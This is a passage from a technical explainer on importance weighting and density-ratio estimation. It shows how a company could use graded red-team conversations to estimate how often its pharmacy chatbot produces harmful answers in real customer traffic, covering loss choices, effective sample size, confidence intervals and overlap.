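
### Normalising and clipping

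The true weights average exactly 1 over the source, because p_S(x) × w(x) = p_T(x), and p_T(x) sums to 1. In the pharmacy example, 0.45 × 2 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.025 = 1. If the estimated weights have an average far from 1, such as 0.6 or 1.7, they are wrong.

The developer can divide the weighted number of harmful conversations by the number of source conversations or by the sum of the weights. The second choice, called self-normalising, keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and cancels any error that multiplies every weight by the same constant, such as a forgotten sample ratio. It also adds a small bias, which shrinks as the source sample grows. Self-normalising barely reduces errors that affect only one kind of input. For example, with the misuse weight at 0.0376, the estimate is 43% too high before normalising and 42% too high afterwards.

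Clipping lowers any weight above a cap to the cap, so that a handful of conversations cannot dominate the estimate. Trimming is harsher and sets those weights to zero. Neither affects the pharmacy's harmful conversations, because their weights are small. But if misuse attempts made up only 0.1% of the source, each would need a weight of 10. Clipping at 5 would then cut the estimated harm rate from 0.00059 to 0.00034, and trimming at 5 would cut it to 0.00009.

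One of Adil and Błasiok's algorithms discards every sample whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold, and they prove that the error in the resulting average is at most roughly the share of target traffic with high ratios. That bound is acceptable for an average near one half, but it would be useless for the pharmacy, because such a small share of its traffic causes most of the harm.

The order of clipping and normalising also matters. Capping weights at 1 lowers the weight of ordinary questions from 2 to 1. These questions are harmless, so the unnormalised estimate stays at 0.00059. But the average weight is now 0.55, and dividing by it gives 0.00107, which is 82% too high.

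A floor can distort the estimate as much as a cap. Researchers often keep predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1 to avoid extreme weights. If the pharmacy raised any prediction below 0.10 to 0.10, each misuse attempt would get a weight of 0.056 and the estimated harm rate would double to 0.0012. When the source is full of red-team prompts, most harmful conversations have low weights, so a developer should be more suspicious of floors than of caps.

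### Fitting the ratio directly

A developer can also fit the weights without going through a classifier. The best-known way is to choose the function a(x) that minimises the average squared error, over the source, between a(x) and the true weight w(x). The true weight is unknown, but expanding the square removes the difficulty:

source mean of [a(X) − w(X)]²

= source mean of a(X)² − 2 × source mean of w(X)a(X) + source mean of w(X)²

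= source mean of a(X)² − 2 × target mean of a(X) + a constant.

The second line becomes the third through the weighting identity, with a(X) in place of the harm Y. Dropping the constant leaves the Riesz loss:

source mean of a(X)² − 2 × target mean of a(X).

The Riesz regression loss needs only ungraded inputs from the source and target distributions. For misuse attempts, which make up 40% of the source and 1% of the target, the loss is 0.40a² − 0.02a, where a is the weight given to each attempt. It is smallest at a = 0.025, the correct weight. The method is named after the Riesz representation theorem, which says that certain averages can be written as weighted averages. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning via Riesz Regression* (2021) uses the loss to estimate causal effects, but Kanamori and colleagues had already used the same squared error for density ratios in 2009.

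The Riesz loss and the logistic loss are more closely related than they look. Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, show that both belong to one family, along with several other losses. Each member starts from a convex function F. If the true weight is w and the estimate is a, the penalty is the gap at w between F and the straight line that touches F at a. For a small error this is about half of F''(w) × (a − w)², where F'' is the second derivative of F. Losses with different F therefore put their emphasis on different weights:

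| Loss | Emphasis F''(w) | At w = 2 (ordinary) | At w = 0.6 (ambiguous) | At w = 0.025 (misuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (Riesz) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 1/[w(1 + w)] | 0.17 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1/w | 0.5 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Itakura–Saito | 1/w² | 0.25 | 2.8 | 1,600 |

The Kullback–Leibler loss minimises a standard measure of the difference between the target distribution and the reweighted source. The Itakura–Saito loss does the same with the two distributions reversed. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every loss in the table leads to the true weights. The losses lead to different weights when the data are limited or the model is too simple to fit every weight well, because the model then fits best where the loss penalises errors most.

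Hines and Miles compared the losses on simulated data with 20 variables and 2,000 training observations. In one task, where the true answer was 1, the typical error in the final estimate with neural networks was 0.078 for least squares, 0.039 for the logistic loss and 0.034 for Itakura–Saito. With boosted decision trees the errors were larger, but the order was the same. They suspect that least squares overfits large weights, and they recommend the logistic or Itakura–Saito loss where overlap is poor. In a second task, where all the true weights were close to 1, the choice of loss made no clear difference.

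In *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, Zellinger (2025) argues for the opposite emphasis, because large weights matter most in many applications and none of the usual losses favours them. Zellinger works out which classifier losses correspond to any chosen emphasis, and proposes new ones whose emphasis rises with the weight. One of them uses e^(2w), which is about 55 at a weight of 2 and 1.05 at a weight of 0.025. Zellinger tested the new losses on choosing settings for neural networks that had to work on a new kind of data. With one selection method they led to better choices on two of three datasets, and with another on all three. However, the new losses give a flatter estimate of the ratio.

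The right emphasis depends on whether the harm comes from inputs with small or large weights. In the pharmacy example, all the harm comes from inputs with weights below 1, so the exponential loss would concentrate on harmless questions, and the logistic loss is a much better choice. If the company wanted to use ordinary chats to predict how its chatbot would do in a red-team exercise, misuse attempts would have the largest weights, and Zellinger's losses would be worth trying.

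### Matching averages

Another group of methods chooses weights that make the source resemble the target on average. The best known is kernel mean matching, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2006. It chooses weights to minimise the largest gap between the weighted source average and the target average of any function in a large class of smooth functions of the input. If the risk h(x) is in that class, a small gap guarantees an accurate harm rate, even if some individual weights are wrong.

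Adil and Błasiok describe the standard guarantee for kernel mean matching. The method needs on the order of (MB/ε)² graded source inputs and (M/ε)² ungraded target inputs, where M measures the size and roughness of the function to be averaged, B is the largest weight, and ε is the error the developer can accept. But they show that a simpler approach, fitting a model of the risk to the source data and averaging its predictions over the target, has the same guarantee. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer kernel mean matching, although it often does better in practice.

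Hines and Miles point out that a class with too few functions does not guarantee good weights, and that a very rich class makes the computation hard. They add that several of these methods produce weights only for the inputs in the sample, not a function that assigns a weight to any input, so the weights can't be checked on held-out data.

A developer can combine matching with a classifier. Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, add a large observational dataset to a small medical trial. They prove that errors in the estimated ratio bias their result only through the average of one function, a prediction fitted to the observational data. So they adjust classifier or Riesz weights only as much as needed to make the weighted average of that function the same in both datasets.

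The pharmacy could do something similar. With the faulty weight of 0.0376, misuse attempts make up about 1.5% of the weighted source but 1% of the logs. Adjusting the weights to match the logs brings the weight back to 0.025 and the harm rate back to 0.00059. In practice the company would not have such neat categories. It would have to match the average predicted risk instead, and errors in that prediction could leave some bias in the harm rate.

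### What theory says about very large ratios

Most proofs about these methods assume that the weights have an upper limit, but this is false in some simple cases. If the source and target are normal distributions with the same variance and different means, the ratio of their densities grows without limit in one direction.

Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, prove that neural networks trained with either the least-squares or the logistic loss can still estimate the ratio at close to the best possible rate, provided that very large ratios are rare enough in the source. For the logistic loss, their proof also requires ratios very close to zero to be rare. A red-team set may well break this condition, since it can contain many prompts that no customer would send. This favours least squares, but only in terms of what they could prove, as a logistic classifier can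 still give such prompts a weight near zero.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid estimating the unbounded ratio directly. They first compare the target with a mixture of target and source. If a share α of the mixture comes from the target, this relative ratio is

w(x) / [α × w(x) + 1 − α],

which can never exceed 1/α. They estimate it, cap it just below that limit and convert it back into an ordinary weight. When α is the target's share of the pooled inputs, the relative ratio is simply c(x)/α, so a domain classifier already estimates the same bounded quantity. The cap then works like ordinary clipping, and their theory shows how to raise it as the sample grows. They assume less than Xu and colleagues about how rare the large weights must be, but they do require the average of some power of the weight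 above the square to be finite.

These results guarantee little at the precision a rare harm requires. Adil and Błasiok give the first complete guarantee for weights from logistic regression, but the number of samples it requires grows as 1/ε⁸. For an error of 0.0003, about half the pharmacy's harm rate, that factor alone is about 10^28. This is an upper bound, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice. The convergence rate in Xu and colleagues' theorem worsens as the number of features grows. For a moderately smooth ratio of 20 features, halving the squared error takes about 64 times as many inputs, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of features or more.

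## How many target conversations a weighted source sample is worth

If the pharmacy has the right weights and each input carries the same risk in both places, the weighted harm rate is correct on average, but another sample of 10,000 source conversations would give a somewhat different answer. We can express the precision of the weighted rate as the number of graded target conversations that would give an equally precise estimate. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is n times the ratio of the variance of a plain average of n target grades to the variance of the weighted average of n source grades.

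Nobody knows these variances in advance, so most people use a shortcut that needs only the weights:

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives the shortcut by treating the weights as fixed numbers and assuming that every grade has the same variance, σ². The weighted average then has variance σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)². A plain average of m grades has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), which is the shortcut.

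The pharmacy's weights average 1, so they sum to 10,000 over the source, and:

sum of w² = 4,500 × 4 + 1,500 × 0.36 + 4,000 × 0.000625 ≈ 18,543

effective sample size = 10,000² / 18,543 ≈ 5,400

By this measure, weighting reduces the effective size of the source sample by almost half. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, suggests a variant that uses logarithms instead of squares, for cases where very large weights make the average of w² infinite. The variant gives about 5,800 conversations here. Neither figure depends on which conversations are harmful.

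*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) treats this as a serious defect, because the same weighted sample can estimate one quantity very well and another very badly, yet the shortcut gives the same effective sample size for both. The shortcut's value also can't exceed n, although a well-chosen source can be worth more than n target observations. In one of the paper's examples, source and target are identical, so all weights are 1 and the effective sample size is n. As the event being measured becomes rarer, the relative error of the estimate grows without limit, but the effective sample size stays at n.

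In the pharmacy example, the shortcut's assumption that all grades vary equally is badly wrong. Ordinary questions account for 97% of the sum of squared weights, but their answers are always harmless, so their grades never vary. Their large weights therefore don't make the estimated harm rate less precise.

The shortcut can be far off, as in a scheduling example from Owen. A software project has ten tasks of random length and takes about 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. Owen simulated 200,000 projects in which four critical tasks ran long, then weighted the results to correct for this. The shortcut gave an effective sample size of about 7,470, but the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than that of 200,000 ordinary simulations. The sample was therefore worth about 240 million ordinary simulations.

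### Precision for a particular harm

A better measure starts from the variance of the weighted harm rate itself. Let p be the target harm rate. Each source conversation contributes wY to the average, where Y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, so:

variance of the estimate

= [source mean of (wY)² − p²] / n

= [source mean of w × wY − p²] / n (Y² = Y, because Y is 0 or 1)

= [target mean of wY − p²] / n (weighting identity, with wY in place of Y)

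= [p × w_harm − p²] / n

Here w_harm is the average weight of a harmful target conversation, written E_target[w | harm] in full. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance:

(w_harm / p − 1) / n.

At the pharmacy, misuse attempts make up 84.7% of harmful target conversations and ambiguous dosage questions the other 15.3%. So w_harm = 0.847 × 0.025 + 0.153 × 0.6 ≈ 0.113, and the relative variance is (0.113 / 0.00059 − 1) / 10,000 ≈ 0.019. The relative standard error is the square root of this, about 14%.

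For a plain sample of m target conversations, every weight is 1, so the same formula gives (1/p − 1) / m. Setting the two equal gives m ≈ 89,000, so the 10,000 source conversations are worth about 89,000 graded target conversations for this harm. That is over sixteen times the usual effective sample size. For any rare harm, the equivalent number of target conversations is close to n / w_harm. Source conversations are worth more than target conversations when w_harm is below 1. This happens when the conversations that turn out harmful in the target are typically of kinds more common in the source, which is why red-team data help.

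The company can estimate the precision from its own data. Elvira and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by the quantity of interest before applying the shortcut, which for a harm rate means using only the harmful conversations. They intend this as a general fix, and it suits rare harms especially well. The expected weights of the harmful source conversations sum to 5.9, and their squares sum to 0.665, which gives 5.9² / 0.665 ≈ 52. The roughly 200 harmful conversations in the source are therefore as informative as 52 equally weighted ones, and the relative standard error is again 1/√52, or about 14%. By comparison, grading all 20,000 logged conversations would turn up about 12 harmful ones.

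Most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous dosage questions. They cause only 15% of the target's harm but 81% of the variance, because the source is likely to contain just one or two harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.6. Doubling the number of dosage questions in the source would cut the relative error from 14% to 11%, while doubling the number of misuse attempts would cut it only to 13%.

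Reusing conversations in the opposite direction is far less efficient. Suppose the company used 10,000 graded conversations from its ordinary traffic to estimate the harm rate in the red-team mixture. Misuse attempts would have a weight of 40, and w_harm would be almost 40. The 10,000 conversations would be worth only about 250 from the red-team mixture, while the usual shortcut would give about 600.

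### What normalising adds

Self-normalising, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, makes the estimate depend on how many heavily weighted safe conversations happen to be in the sample. In large samples, by the approximation that Owen gives, the relative variance becomes about

(w_harm / p + w_safe) / n,

where w_safe is the average weight of a safe target conversation. In the pharmacy example w_safe is about 1.9, which is negligible beside w_harm / p, about 191.

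The new term dominates when the source has almost no ordinary traffic. For example, if a second source of 10,000 conversations has 10 ordinary questions, 2,700 ambiguous dosage questions and 7,290 misuse attempts, each ordinary question has a weight of 900.

| | Original source | Source with 10 ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual effective sample size | 5,400 | 12 |
| Relative error without normalising | 14% | 10% |
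| Worth in target conversations | 89,000 | 160,000 |
| Relative error with normalising | 14% | about 30% |
| Worth in target conversations | 88,000 | 18,000 |

The second source is better without normalising, despite an effective sample size of 12, but much worse with it. Normalising divides by the sum of the weights, which depends almost entirely on the ten ordinary questions in the sample. If chance had put 7 or 13 there instead, the sum would change by about 30%. One way to avoid this is to estimate the weights by counting the kinds of conversation in the same source sample the company is about to weight. The weights then average exactly 1, so normalising changes nothing.

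Normalising the weights also limits how accurate an estimate from any source can be. Owen shows that the ideal source for a normalised estimate would draw only half its sample from the rare event, so the relative error cannot fall below about 2/√n for n conversations, or 2% for 10,000. Without normalising, an ideal source could in principle reduce the error to zero if harm depended only on the input.

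### When ungraded target inputs are the bottleneck

So far the target shares have been exact, but the company has to estimate them from its logs. If it counts the kinds of conversation in N ungraded target inputs, chance variation in the counts adds a relative variance of

(variance of h(x) across the target) / (N × p²),

where h(x) is the probability of harm given the input. For the pharmacy this is about 71 / N. The relative error from this step alone is 38% with 500 ungraded inputs and 6% with 20,000.

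Most of this error comes from the count of misuse attempts. The company expects only 5 among 500 inputs, so its estimate of their share has an error of 45%, and grading more source conversations cannot reduce that error.

| Ungraded target inputs | Error from target shares | Error from source grades | Combined error | Worth in graded target conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38% | 14% | 40% | 10,500 |
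| 20,000 | 6% | 14% | 15% | 75,000 |

The two errors would be equal at about 3,700 ungraded inputs. Below that number, the company would gain more by collecting ungraded conversations, which may cost nothing, than by paying pharmacists to grade source conversations. Even an unlimited source sample would not help much if the log were short. With 500 ungraded inputs, it could never be worth more than about 12,000 graded target conversations. These figures assume that the company can recognise the three kinds of conversation. A classifier that had to learn to tell them apart from 500 inputs would add more error.

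### How many source conversations are enough

The variance formula gives the precision for a known set of weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, asked a more general question, which is how large a sample must be before the method works at all. Their answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the source from the target, which is the target average of ln w. They prove that about

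exp(target average of ln w)

source observations are both necessary and sufficient, provided that ln w does not vary too much around its average. With far fewer, there is some quantity that the method will probably get badly wrong. They argue that variance is a poor guide to this threshold, because a few enormous weights that almost never occur can make the variance huge while the estimate is nearly always accurate.

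For the pharmacy the average of ln w is 0.54, and its exponential is 1.7. This sounds absurdly low, but the theorem is about the absolute error, and an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error when the truth is 0.00059. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore prove a separate version for rare events, in which the estimate divided by the true probability must be close to 1. This version compares the source with only the harmful part of the target. The weight of a harmful conversation relative to that part is w / p, so the threshold becomes

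exp(average of ln(w / p) over harmful target conversations).

In the example, the threshold is about 69 source conversations. Sampling directly from the target makes w equal to 1 and the threshold 1/p, or about 1,700, which is roughly 25 times as many. With a less suitable source, the threshold could be higher than when sampling from the target. If harmful target conversations were typically 50 times as common in the target as in the source, the threshold would be 50 / 0.00059, or about 85,000, and 10,000 source conversations would be too few.

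These thresholds only indicate an order of magnitude. With 69 source conversations, the company would expect between one and two harmful outputs, too few for an estimate. The proofs do not provide a practical margin either. Owen calculated that one of the general theorems guarantees success with 95% confidence only when n exceeds 6.55 trillion times the threshold.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the variance observed in the weighted grades is an unsafe test of whether the company's estimate has converged. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, whatever the source, the target or the quantity being estimated. In one of their simulations, the source was 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target was 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout, even where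 the actual error was large, because the highly informative sequences had not yet appeared in the sample and so their weights could not contribute to the estimated variance. The proof covers the unnormalised estimate, and Chatterjee and Diaconis leave open whether normalised versions fail in the same way.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and give 0.01 as an example of a suitable threshold. The pharmacy's source passes easily, with a share of 0.0002. But for a rare harm, it makes more sense to check the harmful conversations alone. Their weights total 5.9, and a single dosage question with a weight of 0.6 makes up about 10% of that. Even this check can fail, as Chatterjee and Diaconis show with a case in which one rare outcome has half of the target's probability and the largest share looks small until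 that outcome is sampled.

**An exact condition.** Their theorem leaves a gap around the threshold, where it doesn't determine whether the estimate is reliable. In November 2026, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, closed it. They consider a sequence of problems in which the event may become ever rarer while the sample grows. The ratio of the estimate to the true probability converges to 1 if and only if

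w / (n × p)

converges to zero for a randomly chosen harmful target conversation. The denominator is the expected total weight of the harmful source conversations, so the ratio is the share that one such conversation would contribute. In other words, no kind of conversation that causes a real part of the target's harm may depend on a handful of source examples. For the pharmacy the share is 0.4% for a misuse attempt and 10% for a dosage question. The theorem gives no cut-off for a single sample, but it points to the same weak spot as the variance.

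Beh and colleagues also show that an accurate estimate requires many harmful source conversations, but that having many does not guarantee accuracy. The pharmacy expects about 200, yet there is a 22% chance that none of them is a dosage question. In that case the estimate will be about 0.0005, which is 15% too low, and the omission can't be detected from the harmful conversations.

Another of their results, on estimating the probability p that a normally distributed quantity exceeds a very high threshold, is more encouraging. Direct sampling needs far more than 1/p observations, but with the best normal distribution as the source, any growing sample is eventually enough, however rare the event. They don't know whether this holds for events of other shapes. They also conjecture that once direct sampling has enough observations, it may converge faster than importance sampling, because the weights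 here occasionally become extreme. This is not a concern for the pharmacy, where no weight exceeds 2.

### Intervals for weighted counts

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted conversations. Suppose 200 misuse attempts in the source end in harm and no dosage questions do. The estimate is then 0.0005 and the interval runs from 0.00043 to 0.00057, which excludes the true rate of 0.00059.

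Epidemiologists face the same problem when comparing death rates between populations with different age mixes. They weight the deaths in each age group so that the population matches a standard one, and a small group can get a very large weight. In the pharmacy's case, the kinds of conversation are the age groups and the target is the standard population. *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates* (Fay and Feuer, 1997) gives a confidence interval for the weighted rate, treating the count in each group as an independent Poisson variable, the standard model for rare events. Let y be the sum of the weights of the harmful conversations, v the sum of their squared weights, and w_max the largest weight of any group, including groups with no harmful conversations.

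- The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean y and variance v.
- The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of a gamma distribution with mean y + w_max and variance v + w_max².

Both limits are then divided by n. The upper limit is calculated as if the sample had contained one more harmful conversation, from the group with the largest weight. In the example above, y is 5.0, v is 0.125 and w_max is 2, and the interval runs from 0.00043 to 0.00115. It includes the true rate, but its upper limit is about twice as high as the usual one.

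Fay and Feuer test their gamma method on births in Michigan between 1950 and 1964. Among children who were at least the fifth in their family, 740 had Down's syndrome, and the rate adjusted for the mother's age was 75.5 per 100,000. Only 327 of all the children in this category had mothers under 20, and none of the 327 had the condition. Their age group had a weight of 34.63, while no other group's weight exceeded 1.07, so a single case among them would have raised the adjusted rate to 110.2. Two earlier methods gave upper confidence limits of about 84, and the gamma method gave 188.3. In simulations based on these data, the earlier methods' upper limits fell below the true rate 16% and 20% of the time, when they should have done so at most 2.5% of the time, and the gamma limit never fell below it.

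The method has not been proved to be conservative in general. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, call this a conjecture that every simulation so far has supported. They used American death rates to compare the method with three variants that give narrower intervals. Two of the variants often failed to reach 95% coverage when the standard deviation of the weights was more than half their mean, as it is at the pharmacy. The third, which averages the distributions used for the two limits, did almost as well as the original method.

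All these intervals assume that the weights are known and the cases are independent. Red-team prompts built on one template are not independent. Fay and Feuer handle this kind of extra variation by replacing v with a larger estimate of the variance. The company could similarly add the error in its target shares to v, but only as an approximation.

**When no harm appears.** If none of the source conversations is harmful, y and v are both zero. The gamma distribution for the upper limit then has mean w_max and variance w_max², and its 95th percentile is about 3 × w_max. The one-sided 95% ceiling on the harm rate is therefore

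3 × w_max / n,

which is the rule of three with the sample size divided by the largest weight. Suppose that the pharmacists also looked for a second type of harm and found none in the source. The ceiling on its rate would be 3 × 2 / 10,000, or 0.06%, a tenth of what 500 clean target conversations would give. The source is worth 5,000 target conversations for this purpose, not 89,000. Its advantage for the first harm came from the fact that those harms were concentrated in misuse attempts, and the company has no such knowledge about a harm it has never seen.

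For the source with only 10 ordinary questions, w_max is 900 and the ceiling is 27%. Even with nearly 10,000 clean answers to difficult prompts, the second harm could occur in a quarter of the pharmacy's conversations, because it might arise from ordinary questions. If the source contained no ordinary questions, the formula would give a misleadingly low ceiling, because it only includes weights for the kinds of conversation that appear in the source.

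## Overlap between source and target, and the choice of features

If the source has no ordinary questions, the company can't use it to learn how often they lead to harm, however accurate the weights are. The weighting method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of input in the target also occurs in the source. Strict overlap also requires the weights to have an upper limit.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, define both conditions for studies that compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Translated to the domain classifier, overlap means that the true probability c(x) that an input came from the target is never exactly 0 or 1. Strict overlap means that some constant η above zero satisfies

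η ≤ c(x) ≤ 1 − η

for every input.

Estimating a target harm rate requires only the upper limit on c(x). D'Amour and colleagues note a similar one-sided requirement for estimating the average effect of a treatment on the people who received it. When c(x) is 0, red-teamers send the input but customers never do. Its weight is zero, so grading it wastes money but does not distort the estimate. When c(x) is 1, customers send the input but the source has no grades for it. In the pharmacy's pooled data, c(x) is highest for ordinary questions, at 0.80, so the upper limit holds with η = 0.20 and no weight exceeds 2.

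If the source lacks part of the target, the weighted average converges to the harm from the rest of the target. The pharmacy's estimate would converge to 0.0005 instead of 0.00059 if the source had no ambiguous dosage questions, and to 0.00009 if it had no misuse attempts.

### What an accurate domain classifier implies

The best possible classifier assigns each input to the more probable side, so it is right with probability c(x) or 1 − c(x), whichever is larger. Under strict overlap, neither can exceed 1 − η, so D'Amour and colleagues conclude that no classifier can have an accuracy above 1 − η. If a classifier classifies 99% of held-out inputs correctly, then η is at most 0.01.

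This result does not reveal which of the two limits is under strain. The classifier might be accurate only because the source is full of prompts that no customer would send, which is harmless here. A similar argument gives a bound on the largest weight, W. If no weight exceeds W, then p_S(x) is at least p_T(x)/W for every input, so at least a fraction 1/W of the source looks exactly like target traffic. The best a classifier can do is to label all of that fraction as target, which is wrong every time. A third of the pharmacy's pooled inputs come from the source, so

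accuracy ≤ 1 − (1/3)/W.

An accuracy of 99% would mean that some weight is at least 33, and 99.9% would mean that some weight is at least 333. The best classifier for the actual example is 79% accurate, which implies that some weight is at least 1.6, and the largest weight is 2.

High classifier accuracy is therefore evidence against usable overlap, but it does not prove that borrowing will fail. The alternative source discussed earlier had only ten ordinary questions, each with a weight of 900, and a classifier could tell it from the target with 93% accuracy. Its unnormalised estimate of the harm rate was still more precise than the original source's, because the heavily weighted questions were harmless.

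D'Amour and colleagues also prove a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the target average of ln w. When half the pooled inputs come from each side, strict overlap keeps the divergence below

(1 − 2η) × ln[(1 − η)/η],

which is about 4.5 nats for η = 0.01. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) The limit is the same however many features x contains, but the divergence can only grow as the developer adds features. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is present in 60% of target inputs and 50% of source inputs. It contributes only 0.02 nats, and nobody would find it alarming. But independent features add up, so about 220 of them would use up the whole 4.5 nats, and a thousand would produce a divergence of 20. The features in a text embedding are correlated, so their contributions add up more slowly, but there are often hundreds or thousands of them.

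An important exception is when source and target differ only in the distribution of some short summary of the input. Overlap in the summary then guarantees overlap in the whole input. The pharmacy example relies on this. It assumes that the mix of the three kinds of conversation differs between source and target, but that customers and red-teamers write alike within each kind, which is probably not true of real red-teamers.

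A common response to poor overlap is to discard the inputs whose c(x) is close to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of pooled inputs with c(x) between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − accuracy)/η, where accuracy is that of the best classifier. If that accuracy is 99% and the developer keeps only inputs with c(x) between 0.1 and 0.9, at most 10% will remain. Discarding inputs also changes the population whose harm rate is being estimated. D'Amour and colleagues suggest changing the features instead of discarding inputs.

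### The density-chasm problem

When source and target are far apart, the classifier's ratios can also be badly wrong, even if it tells the two sets apart almost perfectly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem and find that it appears once the divergence exceeds roughly 20 nats.

They demonstrate this with two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the truth. Neither the model nor the optimisation could have caused the error, because the model had the right form and only one parameter, and they searched for its best value directly. Each fixed reduction in error required multiplying the sample size.

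Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, explain how logistic regression can fail on a simpler pair, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means m and −m. The logarithm of their true ratio is 2m × x, so the correct slope is 2m. But if every observation from the first distribution is positive and every one from the second is negative, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, and the fitted slope grows without limit. At m = 4 the divergence is 32 nats, and about one observation in 32,000 has the opposite sign to its distribution's mean. A sample of 10,000 from either distribution has a 73% chance of containing no such observation. The sample size needed to avoid the problem grows exponentially with m². A penalty on large coefficients keeps the slope finite, but the weights then depend heavily on the size of the penalty.

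**Telescoping.** Rhodes and colleagues replace the single easy classification task with a series of harder ones. They create intermediate datasets that lead gradually from the target to the source, and write the ratio as a product:

p_T/p_S = (p_T/p_1) × (p_1/p_2) × … × (p_m/p_S).

The method creates each intermediate dataset by pairing target and source examples at random, then blending their numerical features or swapping some features between them. It then trains a classifier on each neighbouring pair of datasets and multiplies the resulting ratios. With 100 samples, the method gave a better answer to the bell-curve problem than a single classifier did with 100,000. It also worked on distributions of 320 variables with a divergence of 80 nats.

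Each classifier learns from only two neighbouring datasets but must then give a ratio for every input. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but saw no ill effects in their own experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), which Rhodes and Gutmann also co-wrote, reports ill effects in a test with two narrow normal distributions and three intermediate datasets. Every classifier was accurate on its own training data but inaccurate on samples from the two original distributions, and the product of their ratios was inaccurate on those samples too.

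Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to distinguish the target, the source and one or more extra distributions that overlap both. The logarithm of the ratio is the classifier's score for the target minus its score for the source. When the true divergence between two distributions was 200 nats, an ordinary classifier estimated 22, telescoping estimated 136, and the new method estimated 203.

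For a borrowed safety evaluation, however, a more accurate ratio may not help. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, a divergence of 20 nats requires about e^20, or 485 million, source observations, even when the weights are exactly right. The pharmacy has 10,000, and almost certainly none of them would resemble a typical target conversation. But if most of the divergence comes from features unrelated to harm, the company can remove those features and may no longer need a more accurate ratio.

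### When useless weights look healthy

Afrin and Shihab ran an ordinary weighting procedure on real tasks with little apparent overlap. They used eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, code generation and summarisation, with 40 items each. A small language model answered the items, and AI judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For every judge and every ordered pair of tasks, Afrin and Shihab fitted a curve to correct the judge's scores on the first task, then applied it to the second. Eight judges gave 448 of these transfers, and five more judges and a second answering model brought the total to 1,176.

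They fitted each curve with and without weights and measured the results with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and always stating a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

The first tests of the method used four artificial shifts built from the records of 12 judges. Each run used 200 source items and 2,000 target items, with 30 runs per judge.

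| Kind of shift | No correction for shift | Estimated correction | Ideal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift designed to need weights | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

In the first test, answers with a below-median score were correct 75% of the time and the rest 25%. The source had mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. The curve could only rise with the score, so it could not fit this pattern, and the result depended on which items had the most weight. Estimated weights did as well as ideal ones. In the second test, the curve fitted well enough without weights. For label shift, Afrin and Shihab corrected for the change in the share of correct answers instead of weighting the inputs. For conditional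 shift, they reversed the relation between score and correctness.

Weighting changed nothing on the real tasks. In the median transfer, the domain classifier ranked every target question above every source question, scoring 1.0. The clipped weights were nearly equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. Because the method had worked on the designed shift, Afrin and Shihab attribute this result to a lack of overlap in the features they used.

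Anyone who looked only at the effective sample size would have concluded that source and target were nearly identical, and the pharmacy could make the same mistake. Suppose its classifier recognised every source conversation as source and gave each a c(x) of 0.001. Every weight would be about 0.0005, and dividing by the average would turn them all into 1. The effective sample size would then be the full 10,000, and the estimated harm rate would be the raw source rate of 0.02015. The average weight before normalising would reveal the problem, because it would be 0.0005 instead of 1.

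Clipping can further hide poor overlap by raising the effective sample size. With 24 weights, a cap at the 95th percentile lowers the one or two largest, which belong to the source items that most resemble the target. A developer should therefore check the classifier's held-out accuracy and the weights before clipping and normalising, as well as the effective sample size afterwards.

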